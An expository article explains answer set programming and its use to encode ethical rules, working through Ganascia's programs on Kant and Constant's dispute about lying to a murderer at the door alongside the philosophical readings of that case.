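# Answer set programming and event calculus encodings of Kantian and rival ethical rules

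## Answer set programming and how it handles exceptions

Since 2007 a small group of researchers, most of them associated with the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia in Paris, has written ethical theories as logic programs and used software to work out what each theory permits. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, encoded an Aristotelian rule of choosing the least unjust act, Kant's categorical imperative, and Benjamin Constant's reply to Kant. He tested all three on a case in which a murderer asks where a friend is hiding, and the person at the door can lie or tell the truth. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wrote a program for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm that would be wrong as a means may be permissible as a proportionate side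 effect. They ran it on the trolley problem, in which a train will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Later work added a medical trial. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, also list similar programs by Luís Moniz Pereira on double effect and by Marek Sergot on a dilemma about a group of diabetic people.

The Paris programs use answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy them without unsupported assumptions. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner illustrate this with Sudoku in *Answer Set Programming: A Primer*, a 2009 tutorial they later updated. The programmer writes rules requiring each row, column and block to contain every digit once, and each answer set is a correctly completed grid. Ganascia tested his programs in 2007 with the solver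 smodels. The usual choice now is clingo, which Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) use in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* to answer questions about short stories.

ASP attracted these researchers because of how it handles exceptions. Many moral rules seem to hold only in most cases. One should not lie or take what belongs to someone else, but circumstances can change the verdict. Not everyone agrees that ethical rules tolerate exceptions, and Kant denied it for lying. Ganascia presents the question as a dispute, which is more careful than Dyoub and colleagues, who call it common understanding that the rules tolerate exceptions. But anyone who wants rules with exceptions needs a logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion, and classical logic does not allow that.

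### Facts, rules and variables

The smallest part of a program is an atom, a statement such as `lie(denial)`. Here it means that the denial, telling the murderer that the friend is not in the house, is a lie. An atom standing alone with a full stop is a fact. A rule has a conclusion on the left (its head) and conditions on the right (its body), with the sign `:-` for "if" between them. Research papers usually print an arrow instead. This two-line program has one fact and one rule:

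```
lie(denial).
wrong(X) :- lie(X), not excused(X).
```

The capital X is a variable, so the rule covers anything one puts in its place: X is wrong if X is a lie and nothing shows X to be excused. Before it looks for answer sets, the solver grounds the program, which means that it replaces each rule with all the copies one gets by substituting the program's constants for its variables. The only constant here is `denial`, so there is only one copy:

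```
wrong(denial) :- lie(denial), not excused(denial).
```

If the program also included a greeting, grounding would produce a second copy of the rule for it, which would never apply because nothing in the program makes the greeting a lie. The number of copies can grow fast. With two constants, a rule with ten variables has 1,024 copies.

Each variable must also be "safe", meaning that it occurs in at least one condition without `not`, which gives the solver the values to try. This affects anyone rerunning the early ethics programs. One of Ganascia's printed rules makes murder worse than any act A if the program cannot derive that murder is better than A. The only condition containing A has a `not`, so clingo would reject the rule without an added condition such as `action(A)`.

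### Two kinds of negation

The `not` in these rules is negation as failure, so `not p` is true when the program cannot derive `p`. ASP also has classical negation, written ¬p in papers and `-p` in solver code, which is true only if a fact or rule establishes that `p` is false.

Eiter and colleagues explain the difference with an example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. An agent at a level crossing should cross if no train is coming. Slightly simplified, there are two ways to write this:

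```
walk :- at_crossing, not train_approaches.
walk :- at_crossing, -train_approaches.
```

Suppose the agent is in thick fog and has no information about trains. With `not train_approaches`, it walks because it cannot derive that a train is coming. With `-train_approaches`, it stays where it is until it can derive that no train is coming. The cautious version is plainly better for a railway.

Anyone who encodes a moral rule must choose between negation as failure and classical negation for each negative condition, and that choice determines who bears the burden of proof. Ganascia's Aristotelian program lets a person perform an act if the act is `not unjust`, where `not` is negation as failure. The program therefore permits any act about which it contains no relevant information. With classical negation, it would permit such an act only once the act was shown to be just.

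The two negations together give the standard form of a default rule, a rule that applies unless an exception to it can be derived. Birds fly, unless one can establish that this one does not:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not -flies(X).
-flies(X) :- penguin(X).
```

With both negations, a statement `p` is true in an answer set that contains `p`, false in one that contains `-p`, and unknown in one that contains neither. No answer set contains both `p` and `-p`.

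### What counts as an answer set

A program without any `not` has a least model, the smallest set of atoms that satisfies all its rules. One computes it by starting with the facts and repeatedly adding the head of every rule whose conditions are all in the set, until nothing new appears. Atoms that support only each other are never added. If a program contains only the rules `a :- b` and `b :- a`, its least model contains neither `a` nor `b`, because each rule needs the other's head first.

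Negation as failure breaks this step-by-step method. Whether a rule with `not p` applies depends on whether `p` turns out to be underivable, which may in turn depend on whether that very rule applies. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, got around the difficulty by guessing the outcome and then checking it:

1. Guess a set of atoms M.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not a` where `a` is in M.
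3. In the rules that remain, delete all conditions with `not`.
4. Compute the least model of what is left. If it is exactly M, then M is an answer set.

The program left after step 3 is the reduct of P with respect to M, written P^M. The set M is an answer set of P if M = LM(P^M), where LM stands for the least model. M determines what is assumed not to be the case, and the rules must then derive exactly M from those assumptions. Gelfond and Lifschitz described such sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold", a phrase they took from earlier work on the logic of belief.

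Answer sets were originally called stable models. Lifschitz writes in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that the philosopher Kit Fine and the computer scientists Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux independently reached essentially the same idea. Gelfond and Lifschitz added classical negation in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (1991) so that programs could deal directly with incomplete information. They also showed that the extended programs are a special case of default logic, which Raymond Reiter had published in 1980.

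### Four small programs by hand

**A lie with and without an excuse.** Take the grounded program about the denial, and guess M = {`lie(denial)`, `wrong(denial)`}. The atom `excused(denial)` is not in M, so no rule goes, and the condition `not excused(denial)` drops out. The reduct is:

```
lie(denial).
wrong(denial) :- lie(denial).
```

Its least model is {`lie(denial)`, `wrong(denial)`}, which is M, so M is an answer set, and it is the only one. Another candidate, {`lie(denial)`, `excused(denial)`}, also satisfies both lines of the program. In classical logic it is as good a model as M, because the rule there means only "a lie is wrong or excused". But if one guesses this set, step 2 deletes the rule and leaves a reduct containing only the fact `lie(denial)`. The least model of that reduct does not include `excused(denial)`, because nothing in the program derives it, so the set is not an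 answer set.

If the fact `excused(denial).` is added to the otherwise unchanged program, the guess {`lie(denial)`, `excused(denial)`} gives a reduct with two facts and no rules, whose least model is the guess itself. Adding `wrong(denial)` to the guess makes it fail, because no remaining rule produces that atom. The program therefore no longer yields the conclusion that the denial is wrong. A conclusion that can be lost when a fact is added is defeasible, and a logic that permits such losses is nonmonotonic.

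The program has only stopped deriving that the denial is wrong; it has not derived `-wrong(denial)`, let alone that the denial is permissible. The programmer also supplied the excuse as a fact, having decided what excuses a lie before the solver started.

**Two rules that each hold if the other fails.** Suppose the person at the door will tell the truth unless they lie, and lie unless they tell the truth:

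```
tell_truth :- not tell_lie.
tell_lie :- not tell_truth.
```

There are four possible guesses.

| Guess M | Reduct | Least model | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `tell_truth.` `tell_lie.` | both atoms | no |
| `tell_truth` | `tell_truth.` | `tell_truth` | yes |
| `tell_lie` | `tell_lie.` | `tell_lie` | yes |
| both atoms | no rules | nothing | no |

The program has two answer sets, and none of its rules favors one over the other. This looked like a defect in 1988, when Gelfond and Lifschitz wanted each program to have one definite meaning and excluded programs with several stable models from their semantics. Answer set programming took shape in the late 1990s, when researchers started to treat each answer set as one solution to a problem.

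**An integrity constraint.** A rule without a conclusion deletes every answer set that satisfies its conditions. Add this line to the two rules about truth and lying:

```
:- tell_lie.
```

The constraint removes the answer set containing `tell_lie` and leaves {`tell_truth`}. Constraints can only remove answer sets. A program that consists solely of `:- not tell_truth.` requires the person to tell the truth, but it has no answer sets, because the empty set violates the constraint and no rule supports the atom in {`tell_truth`}. Forbidding every alternative to an act in ASP therefore doesn't replace a rule from which the act follows.

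**"p if not p".** The last program has one rule:

```
p :- not p.
```

If the guess is the empty set, the reduct is the fact `p.`, whose least model is {`p`}. If the guess is {`p`}, step 2 deletes the rule, so the least model is empty. Neither guess equals the least model it leads to, so the program has no answer set. Adding this rule to any program that does not otherwise mention `p` removes all of that program's answer sets.

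Integrity constraints rely on this behaviour. The line `:- tell_lie.` is shorthand for `falsity :- not falsity, tell_lie.`, where `falsity` is an atom that occurs nowhere else. The rule has no effect unless the candidate contains `tell_lie`, in which case it reduces to "falsity if not falsity" and the candidate fails.

A program can have several answer sets, or none, only if some atom depends on itself through `not`, or if the program contains constraints, classical negation or the choice devices described below. One can check for such a loop by drawing an arrow from the head of each rule to each of its conditions and marking the arrows that pass through a `not`. A program is stratified if no loop of arrows contains a marked one. The program about the excused lie is stratified, because one can settle first what is excused and then what is wrong. A stratified program of plain rules has exactly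 one answer set. If constraints are added, it has at most one, because a constraint may rule out that answer set.

A loop through `not` can be harmless. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of a two-player game in which a position is winning if some move from it leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent, so "winning" depends on itself through a negation. If the only legal move goes from position 1 to position 2, there is still a single answer set, in which position 1 wins. If the move back from 2 to 1 is also legal, there are two answer sets, one for each position as the winner.

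### Choice rules and disjunction

Writing pairs of rules with crossed `not`s is a clumsy way of offering alternatives, and current solvers accept a choice rule instead:

```
1 { tell_truth ; tell_lie } 1 :- asked.
```

If somebody asks, the answer set must contain exactly one of the atoms in braces, because the numbers set both the lower and upper bounds to one. Without them, any selection would be allowed, including none or both. Borroto and colleagues describe the extra step that the reduct needs for such rules. If the guess respects the bounds, the reduct replaces the choice rule with an ordinary rule for each atom that the guess selected, such as `tell_truth :- asked.`, and this rule gives the atom its support. If the guess breaks the bounds, the head becomes a contradiction and the guess fails.

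An older device is disjunction in the head of a rule, such as "`tell_truth` or `tell_lie`, if `asked`". The reduct may then have several smallest models instead of one, and each guess that equals one of them is an answer set. Here the result is the same as with the choice rule. The "or" is inclusive, however, so both atoms can hold when other rules require it. The three disjunctions "a or b", "b or c" and "a or c" together have three answer sets with two atoms each, because no single atom satisfies all three. Adding the rule `a :- b` to "a or b" leaves only {`a`} as an answer set, since {`a`, `b`} includes `b` unnecessarily.

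Ganascia used disjunctive heads to let an agent choose a maxim, which for Kant is the rule a person acts on. One disjunction makes the agent either adopt the maxim of telling the truth or not adopt it, with "not" expressed by classical negation. A second does the same for lying. Together they produce four combinations, and a constraint rules out adopting both maxims. That leaves truth-telling, lying and neither for the rest of his Kantian program to test.

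### Some answer sets or all of them

When a program has several answer sets, a statement is a brave consequence if it holds in at least one of them and a cautious consequence if it holds in all of them. With the fact `asked.` added to the choice rule above, `asked` is both a brave and a cautious consequence, while `tell_truth` and `tell_lie` are only brave consequences.

Brave and cautious consequence differ most when a program has no answer sets. No statement is then a brave consequence, because it would have to hold in at least one answer set. Every statement is a cautious consequence, because there is no answer set in which it fails. If "obligatory" is defined as "true in all answer sets", a contradictory moral code therefore makes every act obligatory, unless the definition also requires that at least one answer set exists.

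Cautious consequence has a further property that matters for anyone who types extra facts into a program. In classical logic it is harmless to write down as a premise something that one has already proved. Eiter and colleagues show that in ASP it is not, with this program:

```
b :- not c.
c :- not b.
a :- not a.
a :- b.
```

The program has one answer set, {`a`, `b`}. The set {`a`, `c`} fails because without `b` nothing supports `a`, and `a :- not a` rules out any set that lacks `a`. Adding `a.` as a fact makes {`a`, `c`} a second answer set, even though the program already yielded `a`, so `b` no longer holds in every answer set.

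## Kant and Constant on lying to a murderer

Ganascia's test case, the murderer at the door, comes from a political dispute of the 1790s. In 1796 the French politician and author Benjamin Constant published a pamphlet, *Des réactions politiques*. In it he criticized a "German philosopher" for claiming that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, has taken refuge in our house. A translation appeared in a German journal the next year. According to Wood's (2012) introduction to *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, the journal's apparent editor, Karl Friedrich Cramer, added a note saying that Constant had told him the philosopher was Kant. Kant defended the claim that same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*.

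Timmermann (2025) writes in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that nothing else Kant wrote has put so many students off his ethics as this essay. The essay's verdict is easy to program with a single rule that makes every lie wrong. The reasons for it are harder to represent, and a program could easily reach the verdict of either Kant or Constant on grounds that he himself rejected.

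### Constant's argument

The argument, as Kant quotes it, has three premises:

1. A duty in one person corresponds to a right in another, so where there are no rights there are no duties.
2. Telling the truth is therefore a duty only towards someone who has a right to the truth.
3. No one has a right to a truth that harms others.

The truth about the hiding place would harm the friend, so the murderer has no right to it and nobody owes it to him. The person who answers the door may therefore lie, but a duty to lie would need a further premise about helping friends.

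The third premise identifies some people who lack a right to the truth, but none of the premises identifies anyone who has one, so the programmer must again choose a default. Either hearers have the right unless the program can derive that the truth would harm someone, or they lack it unless the program can derive that they have it. Constant presumably meant the first, since he starts from the claim that telling the truth is a duty.

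Constant's other argument is that the duty to tell the truth, if taken "singly and unconditionally", would make all society impossible. Varden (2010) takes him to mean that people could not in practice protect themselves against violent aggressors. Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie*, follows the historian Stephen Holmes in tracing this worry to the French Revolution, when an honest answer to the police could send a friend to the guillotine.

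Constant thought his position preserved the principle of truthfulness. He held that one must never abandon a true principle, and that when a principle seems impossible to apply, we are missing an intermediate principle that connects it to the case. His example is the principle that laws bind only those who helped to make them. A very small society can apply this directly, but a large one would fall apart if it tried, so it needs the intermediate principle that people may contribute through representatives. For truthfulness, the intermediate principle is that the duty is owed only to hearers with a right to the truth.

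### Kant's reply

Kant calls Constant's remark about intermediate principles sound, but he thinks such a principle can only define more closely how a rule applies to actual cases. It can never add an exception, because a rule with exceptions is not universal and so not a principle. They therefore agree that true principles always hold, but disagree about whether "only towards someone who has a right to the truth" clarifies the duty or adds an exception to it. Kant thinks it adds an exception, and that Constant abandoned his own principle without noticing.

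Kant also thinks the phrase "a right to the truth" is confused. Whether a statement is true does not depend on anyone's will, so truth is not something one person can grant or refuse another. People can control their truthfulness, which means saying what they believe. If the friend has left without the householder's knowledge, "he is not here" is true but still a lie. An encoding that defines a lie as a false statement would miss this case.

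Kant then narrows the case to someone who cannot avoid answering yes or no. He asks whether such a person has a right to be untruthful, and whether they might even be bound to be untruthful when unjust compulsion forces the statement from them and a lie would prevent a crime. He answers no to both, in roughly these steps:

1. Truthfulness in statements one cannot avoid is a duty to everyone, however great the disadvantage to oneself or anyone else.
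2. Someone who lies to the murderer does the murderer no wrong, since he had no business compelling an answer.
3. The liar nevertheless does what they can to make declarations in general lose credit, and with them all rights based on contracts.
4. This wrongs humanity, even if it wrongs no particular person.

Constant's first premise is that each duty corresponds to a right held by the person to whom it is owed. Kant's second and fourth steps are inconsistent with this premise, because the duty not to lie holds even when the hearer has no complaint. A program that follows Kant therefore cannot derive the wrongness of a lie from a wrong done to its hearer.

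Kant distinguishes harming someone from wronging them. The truthful answer may harm the friend, but Kant regards that harm as an accident, because a person who must speak and must be truthful has no free choice. In his view, the friend also has no claim to have others lie for him. Critics will object that the householder can foresee the harm. Kant's distinction allows for this and denies only that the harm counts as the householder's deed.

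### The friend who has slipped out

The best-known passage of the essay is about responsibility for the consequences of your answer. Suppose you believe your friend is inside, but he has slipped out unobserved. If you truthfully say that you think he is at home, the murderer searches the house without finding him, and neighbours may arrive and seize the murderer during the search. If you lie and say that he is out, the murderer leaves, meets him on the way and kills him. Kant says that others may then justly accuse you of causing his death. A liar must answer for the consequences even before a civil court, "however unforeseen they may have been", while public justice can find no fault with someone who told the truth.

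Kant's argument is about responsibility. It would be a weak argument that honesty leads to better results, because we can just as easily imagine that the friend is still upstairs, as the householder believes, in which case telling the truth would get him killed and lying would save him. Both answers affect where the murderer goes, but on Kant's view only the lie makes the speaker liable for the result. A program that assigned responsibility only by tracing causes would treat the two answers alike, so it needs a separate rule that makes liability depend on whether the speaker lied.

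Kant tells a similar story in the part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) on virtue. A servant, following orders, says his master is not at home, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime that a guard would otherwise have prevented. Here the servant's own conscience holds him responsible, because his lie violated a duty to himself. Wood suggests that Constant was reworking this example, but that is unlikely if the pamphlet came out in 1796, a year before Kant's book.

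### Why the essay is not the universalization test

Many readers assume that Kant condemns the lie because the liar could not will the lie's maxim as a universal law, which is the test in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A false promise to repay a loan fails this test because nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need of money made them.

Varden points out that the 1797 essay never discusses universalizable maxims and instead asks how a public court should treat someone who lied. In Kant's system this is a matter of right, which covers how people's outward freedom can coexist under common laws, whereas ethics covers the maxims and motives people act on. Wood goes further and says that deriving the duty not to lie from the *Groundwork* spoils most of the arguments in the literature.

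Kant's claim that a lie makes declarations lose credit is easily confused with his point about false promises. According to Wood, Kant means that contracts and trials rely on people being entitled to trust certain statements, so a rule permitting false ones would contradict the practice it belongs to. Kant is not predicting that one lie will shake public trust or imagining a world in which everybody lies. Ganascia's Kantian program tests maxims, so it follows the *Groundwork*, even though its example comes from the essay.

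In *O prawie do kłamstwa z miłości do ludzi* ("On the right to lie from love of humanity"), Brandhorst grants that Kant explicitly says his essay concerns only a duty of right, but questions whether this purely legal reading can clear the essay of any doubtful thesis.

### What the legal readings permit

The legal readings also disagree about the murderer. Wood bases his on Kant's technical term "declaration", which means a statement on whose truthfulness others are entitled to rely, such as testimony under oath or the terms of a contract. A false declaration is a lie, while other intentional untruths are "falsifications", which violate no duty of right. Kant says in his lectures that if an enemy takes someone by the throat and demands to know where their money is, the victim may hide the information, since the enemy means to misuse it. A stranger with murderous intent normally can't demand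 a declaration either, so Wood thinks that most untruths told to murderers would be permissible. On his reading, Kant's prohibition applies only if a declaration is unavoidable but not extorted by force.

Wood doubts that a murderer at the door could ever meet those conditions, and he offers a better example. A prosecutor asks a witness under oath a question whose true answer will convict a friend the witness knows is innocent. Wood would tell the truth, unless the trial was a sham. The example makes Kant's principle much easier to accept, but Wood's reading of the essay has a problem, because Kant himself says that unjust compulsion forces the answer from the speaker, which sounds a lot like extortion.

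Mahon (2009), in *The Truth About Kant On Lies*, finds three senses of "lie" in Kant. The ethical sense is the broadest and includes lies to oneself, while the juristic sense covers only lies that harm particular other people. A lie in the sense of right falls between these and includes any lie told to others, even to those bent on harming the innocent, so a lie to the murderer still counts as a lie in this sense. Kant's legal theory permits lies that take away nobody's rights or property, but Mahon (2012), in *Kant on Lying as a Crime against Humanity*, argues that this is consistent with Kant's essay.

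For Varden, lying to the murderer is wrong "in general" but wrongs nobody in particular, and a court would not punish the lie itself. The liar becomes punishable if the lie contributes to a bad outcome. She compares the liar to someone whose false directions send a stranger into an unsafe neighbourhood, where he is robbed. In her view, the liar becomes a co-author of what follows by deceiving another person about the world in which that person acts.

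A prior agreement can change this result. If the friend and the householder agreed on the lie, and the friend then ran out anyway, Varden thinks the friend took the risk on himself. She also argues that there was no duty to tell the truth to a Nazi officer looking for Jews in hiding, because the Nazi regime destroyed the legal order that the duty depends on. To express her position, a program would need to distinguish at least a general wrong, a wrong to a particular person and liability for consequences, so a single atom for "wrong" would not be enough.

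### Korsgaard on dealing with evil

In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) asks what Kant's ethics implies about the case, regardless of what he says in his essay. She applies two versions of the categorical imperative and reaches different answers.

The Formula of Universal Law is the *Groundwork* test described above. On her reading, a maxim fails if universal practice would stop the action from achieving its purpose. Lying usually fails, since it works only because most people are truthful. But a murderer who asks the householder for information probably hides his purpose and assumes that the householder doesn't know who he is. Even if everyone lied to murderers and he knew it, he would still expect an honest answer. The lie would still work as a universal practice, so the test permits it.

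The Formula of Humanity requires treating people always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out any action to which the other person could not possibly assent. Nobody can assent to being deceived, because people who don't know about the deception can't agree to it, and people who do know are no longer deceived. On this reading, the formula forbids every lie, including the lie to the murderer.

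Korsgaard concludes that Kant was wrong to think the formulas equivalent. She proposes using them at two levels, with the Formula of Humanity as the ideal for ordinary life and the Formula of Universal Law as a minimum that holds even when dealing with evil. So one may lie to the murderer, and the duty to help others and the duty not to let one's honesty become a tool of evil both favour doing so. She still agrees with Kant that lying is not a duty of justice, and that someone who tells the truth is not an accessory to the murder.

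Korsgaard's first result depends on the murderer concealing his purpose, which Constant's example does not mention. If he announces it, she says, the argument fails and one should refuse to answer, although one may lie if he uses force. The test does not depend on whether his purpose is wicked. If a philanthropist poses as a survey-taker to find deserving people to give money to, and you see through it, the same reasoning does not forbid lying to him to get the money. Korsgaard accepts this, but adds that the reasons in favour of lying to the murderer are absent here.

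### Choices for the programmer

Anyone who encodes the case has to settle four things before a solver can return a verdict:

- Who is the hearer? Constant needs to know whether the hearer has a right to the truth, Wood whether he can demand a declaration, and Korsgaard whether he is deceiving the speaker. In Kant's essay the duty is the same towards everyone.
- Is silence possible? Kant assumes that it is not. If the option of adopting neither maxim in Ganascia's Kantian program stands for silence, the program represents a different case.
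- How should one describe the maxim? "Lie when it is useful" and "lie to a murderer who is hiding his purpose" can get different results from the same test.
- Do outcomes count? For Constant, harm to others removes the duty. For Kant it leaves the duty intact, but the liar answers for what follows, so the program also needs the order of events and what the householder believed.

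## What several answer sets, one or none say about a moral choice

The first of Ganascia's three programs encodes the Aristotelian rule of choosing the least unjust act. *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones* (Larroque, 2014), a French survey of such programs, lists a later version of it under consequentialism. That label fits better than "Aristotelian", because the program compares actions by their worst consequences and contains nothing about virtue or character.

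### The rules for just and unjust actions

The programmer supplies the consequences of each action and a ranking, in which `worse(C,D)` means that C is worse than D. A consequence C counts as a worst consequence of an action unless the action has another consequence D that is worse than C while C is not worse than D. The last condition matters because the ranking can make two consequences worse than each other.

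Two rules then compare the actions. With shortened names, they are:

```
just(A)   :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
unjust(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

An action is just if some action has a worse worst consequence and the program does not derive that the action itself is unjust. It is unjust if some action has a less bad worst consequence and the program does not derive that it is just. The remaining rules turn these verdicts into a decision:

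```
act(A) :- answers_question(A), not unjust(A).
:- act(A), act(B), A != B.
answered :- act(A).
:- not answered.
```

The agent must give exactly one answer, which can be any that the program does not derive to be unjust. In the constraint against giving two answers, Ganascia prints `action` where he must mean `act`. No rule derives `action`, so the constraint as printed would never eliminate an answer set, and the program would not produce the results he reports.

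This constraint also makes the program choose the best action. Suppose the programmer ranks three possible answers from best to worst. The best answer is just, the worst is unjust, and the middle one could be either, because it is better than one answer and worse than another. If the middle one were just, the agent would give both it and the best answer, which the constraint forbids. This leaves one answer set, in which the agent gives only the best answer.

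### Running the program on the murderer

For the murderer at the door, Ganascia makes every action a consequence of itself and adds that telling the truth leads to a murder. Counting actions among their own consequences allows a lie to be bad even if it harms nobody. He then ranks lying and murder with two default rules:

```
worse(lie,A)    :- not better(lie,A).
worse(murder,A) :- not better(murder,A).
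better(A,A).
```

Lying is worse than any given thing unless the program shows that lying is better than it, and the same rule applies to murder. The last line prevents things from being worse than themselves. Since the program contains no comparison between lying and murder, it derives both that a lie is worse than a murder and that a murder is worse than a lie.

Ganascia reports that half of the answer sets have the agent tell the truth and half have the agent lie. One can check this by hand. The worst consequence of the truth is the murder, and the worst consequence of the lie is the lie. Each is worse than the other, so the ranking conditions hold in all the relevant rules, which reduce to:

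```
just(truth)   :- not unjust(truth).
unjust(truth) :- not just(truth).
just(lie)     :- not unjust(lie).
unjust(lie)   :- not just(lie).
```

The truth can therefore be just or unjust, and so can the lie, independently of each other. That gives four combinations:

| Truth | Lie | What the agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| just | unjust | tells the truth | answer set |
| unjust | just | lies | answer set |
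| just | just | gives both answers | violates the limit of one answer |
| unjust | unjust | gives no answer | violates the duty to answer |

Ganascia does not list these combinations, which come from working through his rules by hand. He speaks of halves, presumably because his program also contains other people and actions, and the verdicts about them multiply the number of answer sets equally on both sides.

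In each remaining answer set, the agent does something just and avoids something unjust. Philosophers usually reserve the word "dilemma" for a case in which the agent does wrong whatever they do. The last row of the table, where both answers are unjust and the agent stays silent, is such a case. It would be a third answer set if the program did not require the agent to answer.

Adding the fact `better(lie,murder)` leaves only one answer set, in which the agent lies. The lie is no longer worse than the murder, so no rule can make the truth just or the lie unjust. Without that fact, if telling the truth does not lead to murder, the lie is worse than the truth but the truth is not worse than the lie, so the agent tells the truth. The program therefore gives sensible results in ordinary conversation and needs the added fact only when the choice is between lying and murder.

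Ganascia acknowledges that no general principle supports the preference for lying over murder, so the programmer has to state it without justification. The abstract of his journal article from the same year, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (Ganascia, 2007), names clarifying assumptions as one of two advantages of such programs. The Aristotelian program has that advantage, since a reader can see that the whole verdict on the lie depends on one line that the programmer wrote.

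### Four ways to read two answer sets

Two answer sets can mean that the agent faces a true dilemma, that both options are permissible, that nobody has ranked the options, or that some fact about the world is missing. The solver's output may look the same in each case, but the agent should respond differently to each.

Larroque, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, defines a true dilemma as a situation in which, objectively, no choice is right or better than another. Each of Ganascia's two answer sets contains one just option and one unjust option, so they describe neither a true dilemma nor two equally permissible options. If both answers were permissible, the agent could pick either answer set, but the program deletes the combination in which both are just.

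Two answer sets best match a pair of wrongs that nobody has ranked, since a single `better` fact settles the choice. The match is imperfect because the two answer sets depend on Ganascia's defaults, which turn a missing comparison into two opposed ones. Without these two default rankings, nothing is worse than anything else, so neither answer is unjust and the agent gives both. Since the program allows only one answer, it then has no answer set. The program is also the same whether the programmer hasn't yet decided which wrong is worse or thinks the two are incomparable.

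When information about the world is missing, the answer sets differ about facts. In Kant's story, the householder does not know whether the friend has slipped out. One could write this as a choice rule:

```
1 { inside ; slipped_out } 1.
```

The program now has at least one answer set for each possibility, and the best reply to the murderer may differ from one possibility to another. But the householder can't choose where the friend is, so it would be a mistake to pick the more attractive answer set and act on it.

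*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) counts norm violations twice, once according to the facts and once according to the agent's beliefs. In one example, an agent decides whether to move right when a cyclist may be there. Moving right is objectively best if there is no cyclist, but given the agent's beliefs it is best not to.

### Dilemmas in philosophy and in answer sets

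Bas van Fraassen argued in 1973 that obligations can really conflict, and that a logic of obligation should be able to represent such conflicts. Larroque describes how John Horty modelled this proposal with Reiter's default logic, in which conflicting norms can produce several "extensions", the counterpart of answer sets. Horty's 1994 work on moral dilemmas considers two ways to derive obligations from these extensions. One accepts any obligation that follows from at least one extension, which corresponds to brave consequence, and the other accepts only those that follow from all of them, which corresponds to cautious consequence.

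On the brave reading, an act is obligatory if it occurs in at least one extension, so the householder ought to tell the truth and also ought to lie. It does not follow that they ought to do both, because no extension contains both acts. This reading keeps the conflict, as van Fraassen wanted. The cautious reading removes it by treating only what holds in every extension as obligatory, so the householder ought to give one of the two answers, but not either one in particular.

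Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas do not show a moral code to be inconsistent. She defined a code as consistent if people could obey all of its rules in some possible circumstances. In a dilemma both obligations remain binding, which gives people a reason to arrange their lives so that such conflicts don't arise. Ganascia's program does not represent this idea, because the answer set where the lie is just contains no broken duty for the liar to regret.

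### Permissions in separate answer sets or in one

How a program represents permission also affects what its answer sets mean. The trolley program by Berreby and colleagues appears to give each permissible action its own answer set, while the group's 2017 framework lists all permissions in one. If the householder may either tell the truth or lie, the older design produces one answer set with `act(truth)` and another with `act(lie)`. The newer design produces a single answer set containing `permissible(truth)` and `permissible(lie)`.

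The difference between the two encodings matters most when no action is permissible. A program that gives each permissible action its own answer set has none in that case, and the user cannot tell whether the cause is a moral dilemma or a programming mistake. A program that lists permissions within an answer set still has one, which can include the fact that both options are wrong. Other rules can also use the listed permissions, for example to derive that an action is obligatory if it is the only permissible one.

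### When there is no answer set

Suppose one constraint forbids lying, another forbids causing the friend's death, and the householder must answer the murderer. If telling the truth causes the friend's death, the program has no answer set. Without the murderer, it has one answer set, in which the householder tells the truth. The rules are therefore consistent by Marcus's definition, and the lack of an answer set in the first case shows only that nobody can satisfy all of them in that situation.

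A program can also have no answer set because it contains a stray rule of the form `p :- not p`, or because it permits too much, as when Ganascia's program has no ranking and the agent tries to give both answers. To find the cause, one has to remove rules and facts and run the program again.

Ganascia would like a formal guarantee that a system of ethical rules always leads to at least one decision. He suggests requiring local stratification, which rules out loops through `not` in the grounded program. This does not quite guarantee a decision, because a constraint can still delete the program's only answer set, and Ganascia's duty to answer is a constraint. His own rules for `just` and `unjust` would fail the requirement, since each depends on the other through `not`.

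In standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory. In slides for his paper, Larroque derives a contradiction in this logic from the lying case. He contrasts it with a four-line answer set program that is meant to have two solutions, one with the lie and one with the truth and the death. The contrast is fair, but the program needs a correction because no rule in it has lying as its head, so a solver would return the first solution without the lie.

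### Putting a price on a violation

Where an integrity constraint would delete an answer set, a weak constraint keeps it and adds a penalty. In the notation of the solver DLV, the householder's two duties could look like this:

```
:~ tell_lie. [1:1]
:~ friend_dies. [1:2]
```

The numbers in brackets are the weight of the violation and its level of importance. *LPMLN, Weak Constraints, and P-log* (2025) gives the exact definition. The penalty of an answer set I at level l is the total weight of the weak constraints at that level whose conditions hold in I:

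Penalty(I, l) = Σ w, over all constraints `:~ F. [w:l]` with F true in I

One answer set dominates another if it has a lower penalty at some level and the same penalty at every higher level. An answer set is optimal if no other dominates it.

Here telling the truth has a penalty of 1 at level 2 and lying has a penalty of 1 at level 1, so lying is optimal. If both constraints had the same level and weight, both answers would be optimal. The programmer could put them on one level and give the death a weight of 3, but then three lies would be as bad as one death. With separate levels, no number of lies could outweigh a death. Choosing between weights and levels therefore means taking a position on whether enough small wrongs can be as bad as a great one.

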